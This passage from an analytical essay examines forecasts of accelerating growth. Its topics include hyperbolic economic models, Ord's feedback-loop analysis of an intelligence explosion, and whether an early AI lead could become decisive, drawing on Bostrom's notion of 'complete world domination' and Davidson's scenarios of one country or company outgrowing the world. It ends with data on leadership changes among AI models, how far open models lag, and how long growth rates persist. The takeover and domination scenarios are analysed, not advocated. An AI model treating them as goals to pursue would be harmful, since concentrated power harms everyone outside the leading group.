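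Kremer also offers an explanation for the slowdown after the 1960s. As technology improves faster, population eventually cannot grow quickly enough to keep income per person from rising. At high incomes people tend to have fewer children, so population growth falls even while technology keeps advancing. This demographic transition breaks the link that made $r$ equal to 2. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the transition to help explain how 10,000 years of accelerating world output can fit with about 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the leading economies.

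### Gross world product

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the power law to the world's total economic output, which he thought was a better indicator than population of the capacity to innovate. In 1990 dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

The 1960 fit treated history as a smooth curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a change in climate can set growth back. In his preferred estimate, the proportional growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That makes $r$ about 1.55, between 1.15 in AI 2027 and 2 in the population models.

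Early shocks have large effects in this model, because a shock that lowers output also slows later growth. Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories from the same ancient output of $1.6 billion. In one, output reached infinity before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. The median date for reaching infinity from the ancient start was 1527. Starting from the actual output of 2019 moved the median to 2047 and narrowed the 95% range to 16 years either side.

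Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$. The chance is this small mainly because Roodman did not include any uncertainty about whether the equation itself is right.

Roodman tested the model on each period using only earlier data, and the results gave good reason for such uncertainty. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the model underestimated the industrial revolution. All four data points since 1990 were unexpectedly low. He concludes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern predicts.

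The simple power-law line that Roodman draws to 2047 implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output had doubled since 2000, which is an average of about 3.7% a year. Putting this measured rate and his exponent into $1/((r-1)g_0)$, and leaving out the random shocks, gives a wait of about 50 years, until the late 2060s. The forecast based on the level is therefore some 20 years earlier than the one based on the growth rate, whereas the two would agree if the power law still held.

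Roodman thinks the slowdown may be only a pause, as earlier ones were. He argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Standard models produce a constant growth rate because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output can be reinvested in every input, including technology, output in the models almost always explodes or collapses instead of growing steadily.

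### When does a curve reach infinity?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asks which kinds of feedback can produce a singularity when AI systems help to build better AI systems. He notes that many recent models of this process use the power law.

One way to derive $r$ is to let $A$ be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, so that the amount of AI research labour is computing power multiplied by $A$. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work, so labour is raised to a power $\lambda$ of at most 1. New ideas also get harder to find, which subtracts $\beta$ from the exponent on $A$. With computing power held constant, $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, and growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

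Ord then replaces $kA^r$ with any function $f(A)$ that stays positive. Gaining a small amount $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$ of time, and adding up these times gives the wait for any level:

$$t(A^*) = \int_{A_0}^{A^*} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The curve has a singularity if this integral stays finite as $A^*$ goes to infinity. For $f(A) = A^2$, the integral approaches $1/A_0$, so the curve has a singularity. For $f(A) = A$, the integral is $\ln(A^*/A_0)$, which grows without limit, so exponential growth has no singularity.

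The starting level sets the lower end of the integral, but whether there is a singularity depends on the upper end. A lower start can therefore delay a singularity but cannot prevent one, as long as growth stays positive along the way. For the same reason, the starting level can matter a great deal even on a curve with no singularity.

One such curve comes from $f(A) = A\ln A$. Its growth rate, $\ln A$, keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential. The integral gives $\ln(\ln A^*)$, minus a constant, and this has no upper limit. (It does rise extremely slowly: it reaches only 5 when $A^*$ is about $10^{64}$.) The solution is

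$$A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$$

which is a double exponential. Ord suggests how this might arise in AI research. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they benefit a little from one another's work, total progress is proportional to $A\ln A$. Double exponentials are not new to the historical literature either. Roodman notes that a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which strongly influenced Kremer's, has solutions of this kind and never reaches a singularity.

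Ord admits that the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in these equations. Multiplying $A\ln A$ by $\ln(\ln A)$ still does not produce a singularity, but squaring the logarithm does. His stronger argument is that the equations leave out the important fact that improvement takes time.

### Feedback loops take time

A differential equation assumes that every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to train a model or manufacture a chip before they can use it to make a better one. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If each loop takes the same time, the level after $n + 1$ loops is

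$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Growth in discrete loops can never reach infinity at a finite date, whatever $f$ is, because only a finite number of loops fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, $f(A) = A^2$ would give hyperbolic growth in continuous time, but the loops produce double exponential growth.

Roodman had made a similar observation about the world economy. He imagined an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough of the output to raise every input from one unit to two. Output then quadruples, because the economy has twice as much labour, capital and skills, and technology makes them twice as productive. In the next generation, the inputs triple and output rises ninefold. Each input therefore follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on, as in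 Ord's equation with $f(A) = A^2$. Roodman notes that continuing the calculation by hand gives very large numbers but never infinity.

Fixed-length loops remove the singularity, but the starting level still matters a great deal. The sequence passes one million in five loops from a start of 1, seven from 0.5, and 16 from 0.1. From 0.1, the early gains are so small that the level is only about 0.6 after ten loops.

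The singularity returns only if the loops become shorter. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th loop. Ord proves that $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date only if the sum of all the $T_n$ is finite and $A_n$ grows without limit. If loop times shrink as $1/n$, their sum is infinite, and there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If they shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, there is a singularity even if the $n$th loop adds only $1/n$ to $A$.

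This makes the generation time more informative than the doubling time. Doublings can get shorter because each loop takes less time or because each loop achieves more, and only shorter loops can lead to a singularity. On the AI 2027 curve, for example, the doubling time falls below one month after 15 doublings. If developers still needed at least a month for each loop, every loop would have to multiply the time horizon by more than two, and by a larger factor each time, to stay on the curve. Progress could still be extraordinarily fast, but the time horizon would never become infinite.

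Ord illustrates shrinking loops with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers that run on computers take two years to double computer speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, or eight if the researchers start at half the speed. This is the case $r = 2$ in the power-law equation.

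If factories need three months to produce new chips, no doubling can take less than that. The doublings then take 24, 12 and 6 months, and every later one takes 3. Growth no longer reaches a singularity, and a thousandfold increase takes 63 months instead of just under 48. Researchers who start at half the speed must still complete an additional 48-month doubling first, so they reach every later level four years late. The three-month minimum doesn't change this delay because it affects only the later doublings.

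### A faster rate, then a ceiling

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some improvement loops are short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself in seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades. AI may shorten all of these times considerably without bringing any of them close to zero.

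He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, provided that each loop keeps improving AI by the same proportion. Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and growth slows.

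How much the starting level matters depends on the phase. Suppose, for illustration, that ability doubles every year at human speed and every month at machine speed. A forecaster who overestimates ability tenfold is off by about 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years at human speed and 3.3 months at machine speed.

While research runs at human speed, making up that shortfall takes 40 months. The delay then carries over to everything that follows, because AI reaches the ability needed to speed up research 40 months later. A forecaster who expects very fast growth later on still has to get the level right at this stage. (If the error is only in the scale, and AI is as useful for research as it seemed, the speed-up itself need not be late.)

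During the super-exponential phase, a given difference in starting level shifts the forecast by less time as doublings shorten from 40 months at the beginning towards 3.3 months at the end. The level also determines how far growth has sped up, so it helps predict both the growth rate and the distance left to cover.

At machine speed, growth is exponential again, so errors in the growth rate again matter more than errors in the level. A tenfold error in the level that arises in this phase shifts the forecast by only 3.3 months, while an error in the minimum generation time affects every remaining doubling. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Delays would also shrink if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, with a year's delay at human speed becoming about five weeks.

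If the ceiling is the same, a lower start affects when AI reaches it but not how capable AI finally becomes. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the physical limits of computer chips and a lack of training data. He also allows that progress might stall earlier because of limitations in the AI system that began the process. In that case, two systems with the same measured ability at the start could level off at very different levels of ability.

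## Whether an early lead widens when growth accelerates

If growth speeds up with the level already reached, rivals on the same curve as the leader reach its fast part later, but the delay never grows. An early lead can seem decisive because the leader enters the fast part while its rivals are still in the slow part.

### The follower's constant delay

Suppose that two rivals obey the same self-driven law, $dA/dt = f(A)$, with $f$ always positive. (The power law $kA^r$ is one case.) The leader starts at $A_0$ and the follower at a lower level, $B_0$. The follower needs a fixed time to climb from its own start to the leader's:

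$$\Delta = \int_{B_0}^{A_0} \frac{dx}{f(x)}$$

At time $\Delta$ the follower stands exactly where the leader stood at time zero. The law depends only on the level, so from there the follower retraces the leader's path:

$$B(t + \Delta) = A(t)$$

This holds for exponential, hyperbolic and even linear growth. The ratio between the rivals behaves differently. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A}{B} = \frac{f(A)}{A} - \frac{f(B)}{B}$$

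which is the leader's proportional growth rate minus the follower's. Under exponential growth the two rates are equal and the ratio stays fixed. If the proportional rate rises with the level, the leader grows faster and the ratio widens. Under hyperbolic growth it widens without limit, because the leader's formula reaches infinity while the follower, still $\Delta$ behind, is at a finite level.

With $r = 2$ and $k = 1$, the solution is $A(t) = 1/(1/A_0 - t)$. Starts of 1.1 and 1.0 then give:

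| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.09 |

At time 0.9 the follower has reached 10, a level the leader passed at time 0.81. The ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 11, but the follower is still about 0.09 behind in time, as it was at the start, so a lead can widen as a ratio without widening in time. Under exponential growth from the same starting levels, with $k = 1$, the two would have reached 2.7 and 2.5 by time 0.9, and the ratio would still be 1.1.

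The leader's recent growth links the two measures. If the leader's level has doubled $n$ times during the last $\Delta$, it is $2^n$ times the rival's. In the earlier illustration, ability doubled every year at human research speed and every month at machine speed. A leader four months ahead would have 1.26 times its rival's ability at human speed and 16 times at machine speed.

If the growth rate depends only on the date instead, as it might with rising investment, the ratio stays fixed and the delay shrinks.

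Delays have a practical advantage over ratios because they don't depend on the scale. Ord points out that progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of playing strength. A program that is six months behind on one scale is also six months behind on the other. A ratio has a clear meaning for revenue or economic output, but a much less clear one for a general score of AI ability.

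### When a head start could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for decisive leads in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the same definition. Bostrom's argument compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, several projects are likely to be going through it at the same time.

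The constant-delay result supports this reasoning. If an explosion takes one month, a follower four months behind won't have started its own when the leader's ends, so for a while the leader would have no rival of comparable ability. In an explosion that takes five years, the same follower would be accelerating too for all but the first four months. The mathematics can't determine what the leader could do with a temporary monopoly.

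Ord makes a similar point about AI systems that improve their successors. He expects this process to widen the gap in ability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But his own model limits the effect. Once each round of improvement takes the minimum possible time, growth can become exponential again, and the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's then stops rising. If both systems later approach the same ceiling, the ratio falls back towards one, though a rival that was four months behind still reaches each level four months after the leader.

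In the Forethought analysis, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He expects growth to become super-exponential once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country can then turn output into more labour, which produces more output. He notes that most economists don't expect such a large acceleration. His simplest model applies the $r = 2$ law to economies with different starting levels, and the largest ends up with almost all world output.

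Taken literally, that model implies enormous delays. Davidson uses the example of the United States and Britain, with US output eight times Britain's and output doubling about every 30 years. Under exponential growth, Britain would be three doublings, or about 90 years, behind. Under the $r = 2$ law, with the United States now growing at that pace, Britain would be about 300 years behind, because it would have to make up the gap at much slower rates. Countries don't grow in isolation, which is why Britain isn't centuries behind in technology.

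Davidson therefore adds that if countries trade, the leader needs more than half of world output, because the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He thinks the United States could plausibly pass half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73%, though a 25% share can't itself grow eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

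A bloc with a bare majority would still take a long time to become dominant. Under the $r = 2$ law, the ratio minus one grows in proportion to the leader's output. A bloc that starts with 51% of the total must grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%, while one that starts with 70% must grow 74-fold. Limits on land, energy or materials could easily stop the first bloc before it gets there. Davidson responds that growth could continue in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He adds that a country with 90% of output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space before others catch up. He leaves open whether a country with 60% could claim more than 60% of those resources.

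The leader must also be willing to lose output in the short run if it cuts off trade, because no country makes everything it needs. It would have to reproduce, for example, the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept that loss, or separate gradually, if output were doubling every year or faster and the damage were soon repaired.

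Davidson is more doubtful about a single company, though he calls the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need nearly nine doublings. That takes about nine months if its factories and robots double monthly, and nearly nine years if they double yearly. Yearly doubling is closer to his estimate for the period just after AI matches people. Whether a one-year head start is decisive depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson later wrote that he found faster doubling more plausible than before, because AI might already have improved itself greatly through better software by that stage.

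### Copying and faster followers

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that those who are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying, and improving on, American training techniques. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of performance against the computing used to answer, made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own on its outputs, and anyone who obtains a robot or a chip can take it apart.

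Trade makes copying harder to prevent. American AI companies would earn most by selling advice to the owners of existing factories, many of them abroad. In Davidson's example, AI systems teach workers in Germany to build better robots, which leaves Germany with the robots. To block such sales, a government would have to act against its own companies' interests. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of allies blocking sales to authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on chip exports.

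In the model, a rival that can reproduce anything the leader had six months ago is never more than six months behind, however low it started. But if copying time is fixed, the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's can still widen as growth accelerates. If the leader's level doubles every month, a six-month lag makes that ratio 64. To hold the ratio steady, copying has to speed up as much as research does.

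The leader's secrets might spread to rivals more slowly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AI systems do the research, no human will hold the important secrets. Staff then couldn't leak them or take them to a competitor, and foreign governments would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Unlike Davidson's argument, this one doesn't require the leader to have half of world output. It does assume that a company can stop its AI systems from leaking secrets and that a more advanced leader is much harder to hack. Nobody has tested either assumption with AI systems that capable.

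Followers may also have a better growth law. A rival with more computing power, or better researchers, could have a higher $k$ in the power-law equation. If both share an exponent above 1, the follower overtakes before the leader's singularity exactly when

$$k_B B_0^{r-1} > k_A A_0^{r-1}$$

The rival with the higher current proportional growth rate reaches infinity first. In the example with starts of 1.1 and 1.0, a follower with $k = 1.2$ draws level at time 0.45 and reaches infinity before the leader. With the exponent implied by AI 2027, about 1.15, a rival ten times behind needs a $k$ only about 42% higher to do the same. If its advantage is smaller, the leader reaches infinity first, whereas under exponential growth any advantage in the growth rate is eventually enough to overtake the leader.

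Diminishing returns shrink a leader's proportional lead even if followers copy nothing. When each gain makes the next one harder, so that proportional growth slows as the level rises, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's moves towards one. With linear growth and $k = 1$, starting levels of 1.1 and 1.0 become 10.1 and 10.0 after nine units of time, so the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.01.

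### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Rivals on the same deterministic curve never change places, so changes of leader are a useful test of whether this simple model describes AI companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead from then until June 2026. These models held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

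The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counted models, not companies. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from the company's own o1-mini. OpenAI had therefore led for 194 consecutive days by the time another model passed o1, about twice as long as either model's own lead. More frequent releases also shorten a model's typical time in the lead, even if one company stays ahead throughout.

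Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much, because Epoch counted any increase in the estimated score. It scored GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro, which replaced it at the top, at 150.5, with uncertainty intervals about nine and ten points wide. Epoch says several models would have held the lead moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant changes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held the lead since GPT-4 lost it, which is evidence against the simplest model, in which whoever is ahead stays ahead. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, because people did most of it during these years, and leads of a few weeks were short enough for one good release to reverse.

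### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, provide a longer record of how quickly followers catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model that reasons at length before answering, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

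Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. For each day in the later period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open model passes if it scores higher in just 5% of simulated re-estimates. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

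The measured lag also varies with the test. Four comparisons give different lags for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. They include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a comparison from its American counterpart, CAISI. Another, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

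| Comparison for GLM-5.2 | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| ECI central scores (Epoch AI) | just below Gemini 3 Pro | about 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI, range also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro) | several closed models | 4 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests, and leading companies don't always release their best models. However, outside hosting services sometimes run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores and makes the gap look larger than it is.

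The newer figures show no consistent trend. AISI puts the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on its own cyber index, and a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly gave about seven months. Those figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown since the spring. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation found another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

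Because the lag is only several months, leading companies can't keep a given level of ability to themselves for long, and one that stops improving soon loses its advantage. Limiting models to cheap hardware adds only a modest delay. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best by a year or less.

Developers that follow the same growth law stay the same time apart whether or not growth accelerates, so a steady lag doesn't show that growth isn't accelerating or that leads are harmless. If a four-month lag applied to METR's time horizons, the leader's horizon would be 1.5 times the follower's with horizons doubling every 196 days, and 2.6 times with horizons doubling every 89 days. The lag also doesn't explain why followers keep up. They may be making the same progress independently, copying the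 leader, or benefiting from the same chips and published research. The record compares only the best open model with the best closed one at each date, so it leaves out the many developers who fell further behind.

Followers who advance independently would stay the same number of months behind under automated research, but those who depend on copying could fall further behind if leaders became better at keeping secrets. If the lag grew in months, on the same tests and with similar computing power on both sides, that would be a sign that followers were copying less effectively, because acceleration along a shared curve cannot lengthen the lag.

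## Whether growth rates last long enough to extrapolate

All the dates and delays calculated so far assume that growth will keep following the same law. Sceptics doubt that it will, because growth rates tend not to last as long as levels do. A rich country is usually still rich ten years later, while a fast-growing one has often slowed down. If that pattern is general, a forecaster may learn more from something's current level than from its growth rate. How long growth rates last differs a great deal between countries, companies and technologies.

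### Countries

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Pritchett and Summers tested how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. They used data on income per person in up to 142 countries from 1950 to 2010. Correlations between adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6% to 13% of the variation in growth between countries in the next. The correlation was weaker over longer gaps, and growth in the 1970s had almost no correlation (−0.02) with growth in the 2000s.

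The same data give a rule for forecasting:

$$\hat g = \bar g + b\,(g - \bar g)$$

Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 30% of the difference between a country's recent growth rate and the average across countries carries over to the next decade, and 20% or less to later ones. Plain extrapolation assumes that all of it carries over, while a forecast that ignores the country's record assumes that none does. If average growth is 2% a year, their estimate implies that a country that has been growing at 8% should slow to about 3.8% over the next decade. Its income would rise by 45% over those ten years instead of more than doubling.

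Suppose that measured growth has one part that lasts and another that is unrelated from decade to decade. If $V_L$ and $V_P$ are the variances of these lasting and passing parts across countries, then

$$b = \frac{V_L}{V_L + V_P}$$

A $b$ of 0.3 implies that about 70% of the variation in a decade's growth is temporary. Pritchett and Summers conclude that climate, culture and institutions mainly affect how rich a country is, rather than how fast it grows. These factors change slowly, so if they strongly affected growth, growth would persist more than it does.

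The forecast for China depends heavily on $b$. Income per person there grew by 9.7% a year between 2000 and 2010. If that had continued, the Chinese economy would have grown from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033, but with the usual regression to the mean it would reach only about $20 trillion. Pritchett and Summers also found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014 to 2018 implied a $b$ of 0.48 across countries, nearly twice the 0.26 they measured over comparable past periods.

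Two of Pritchett and Summers's results favour extrapolation somewhat more. Booms lasted longer than slumps, with an average $b$ of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for the rest. Extending Denmark's 1890 to 1916 growth rate of 1.9% a year for another 94 years also predicts its 2010 income to within about 1.3%. They explain that Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean give nearly the same answer. Extrapolation is riskiest for unusually fast growth, the kind that leads people to forecast a crossover.

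### Companies

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They counted how many beat the median growth rate every year for several years. If one year's growth were unrelated to the next, 3.1% of companies would do this for five years. The researchers also took companies that had beaten the median three years in a row and checked how many did so for three more.

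| Measure of growth | Above median 5 years running | Above median 10 years running | Repeated a 3-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| Operating income before depreciation | 3.6% | 0.3% | 15.1% |
| Profit before extraordinary items | 3.0% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% | 12.5% |

Fast profit growth persisted no more than chance would predict. Chan and colleagues attribute this to competition, which erodes unusual profits. Sales growth did persist, perhaps because shifts in customer demand last for years and because managers can keep raising sales by cutting prices or entering new markets. Even so, nine predictors together, including past sales growth and analysts' forecasts, explained only about 12% of the variation in sales growth over five years and about 3% of the variation in profit growth.

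These results probably make growth look slightly more persistent than it was, because a company had to survive the whole period to count. Median profit growth was 10.6% a year among companies that lasted ten years and 8.2% among those that disappeared after five to ten. The sample is also weak evidence about companies growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of companies increased their sales by more than 27.6% a year over a decade, and Chan and colleagues measured sales per share with dividends reinvested, not total revenue.

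Smart Bear's *The Elephant in the room* (2022), an essay on a startup founder's blog, gives a rule of thumb for faster-growing companies that percentage growth next year will be about 85% of this year's, though with much scatter ($R^2 = 0.51$). The software company HubSpot slowed from about 60% a year to 30% even though it added more revenue each year than the year before. The essay relies on a handful of famous companies, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a base rate.

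### What fading growth does to a crossover

If growth rates fade, a smaller rival may never catch up. Let $B$ grow faster than $A$, and let the gap between their continuous growth rates shrink to a fraction $f$ of its previous size in every period of $L$ years. The total distance that $B$ makes up on the logarithmic chart is then

$$L(g_B - g_A)(f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots) = L(g_B - g_A)\frac{f}{1-f}$$

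$B$ overtakes $A$ only if its total growth in log terms exceeds $A$'s by more than $\ln(A_0/B_0)$, where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting levels. The starting levels affect when the lines cross if growth rates are constant, and also whether they cross if the rates fade.

In the earlier example, $A$ started at 100 and grew 20% a year, while $B$ started at 10, grew 60% a year and caught up after eight years. If both continuous growth rates instead fall to 85% of their previous value each year, $B$'s total gain on $A$ in log terms is $0.288 \times 5.67 = 1.63$, a factor of about 5. $B$ started a factor of 10 behind, so it ends up about half the size of $A$. If it had started at 20, it would have caught up eventually.

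Extrapolation does worse for countries. If one country grows at 8% a year and another, four times as rich, grows at 2%, extrapolation has the poorer country catching up in 24 years. With $L = 10$ and $f = 0.3$, it closes the gap by a factor of only 1.28, and the other country stays about three times as rich. Some countries have done far better than this average, and Pritchett and Summers cite the rise of Japan and the "Asian Tigers" (South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong). They also found that poorer countries had recently tended to grow faster than richer ones with the same growth record, which offset much of the expected slowdown for China and India.

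Fading growth matters much less when a crossover is close. Anthropic trailed OpenAI by a factor of 2.2, and applying the 85% rule to Epoch's growth rates would have delayed the forecast crossover by only about seven weeks.

### Technologies whose rates lasted

Technology costs provide the best evidence for extrapolation. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Coal prices fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled after the first commercial plants opened. Solar power started out far more expensive but became a serious competitor because its cost kept falling for more than half a century.

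Farmer and Lafond tested whether such trends last by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates. For each forecast, they estimated a technology's trend from the previous five yearly changes, then compared the forecast with what happened up to 20 years later. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency for progress to be faster or slower than forecast. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

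Farmer and Lafond's more informative test varied the length of the record. Errors fell as they lengthened it from four yearly changes to 16, by roughly as much as they would expect if the underlying rate had stayed the same. If a technology's true rate had drifted over time, old data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on recent years alone would have done best.

In their error formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the second term comes from not knowing the true rate. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ yearly changes, its share of the expected squared error is

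$$\frac{\tau^2/m}{\tau + \tau^2/m} = \frac{\tau}{\tau + m}$$

Future shocks partly cancel out, but an error in the rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. This is why uncertainty about the rate takes over once the forecast is longer than the record. With five years of data, it accounts for half the expected squared error in a five-year forecast and 80% in a 20-year one. (The formula assumes that the true rate never changes. If it does, the errors are larger.)

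The contrast with countries is partly a result of selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity and gas-fired power plants. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1970s could not have made the same selection, because the later data did not exist yet.

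The variance formula for $b$ suggests another reason why past growth rates are more informative for technologies than for countries. In the technology data, the annual fall in log cost ranged from about 0.01 for carbon black to 0.84 for DNA sequencing, whereas countries' growth rates typically differ by only a couple of percentage points. Past rates are more informative when lasting differences are this large relative to the shocks.

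### Solar power and its forecasters

Some forecasts of solar power installations were too high and others were too low. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with successive forecasts in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. According to Alexander, every year the forecasters expected growth to level off, but it continued.

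Farmer and Lafond made a similar comparison in 2015. An optimistic IEA scenario had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, which the agency had recently raised from 11%. Farmer and Lafond instead extended the trends. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy, while total energy use grew by 2.6% a year. On these trends, solar's share would reach 20% after

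$$t = \frac{\ln(0.20/0.0022)}{\ln 1.425 - \ln 1.026} \approx 13.7 \text{ years}$$

or in 2027. Solar power still supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy in late 2026, so this extrapolation was much too optimistic.

An error in the starting level is unlikely to explain why the forecast was off. Halving solar's share would have delayed the forecast date by only 2.1 years, while an immediate slowdown in growth to 25% a year would have delayed it by nine years, to 2036. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that a forecast of nuclear output based on the trend in 1980 would have been far too high. They offered the calculation to show what past growth implied and did not estimate its error.

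The IEA's forecasters and Farmer and Lafond both knew that solar growth would slow eventually. They disagreed about when.

### Finding the turning point before it arrives

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so many people object to any exponential forecast on the grounds that the curve will turn out to be an S-curve. The standard equation for one is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA\left(1 - \frac{A}{L}\right)$$

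where $L$ is now the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is $g(1 - A/L)$, so it falls by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling that $A$ has reached. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows 1% more slowly than it did at the start, and one at 10% grows 10% more slowly. The level falls behind the original exponential by the same percentages.

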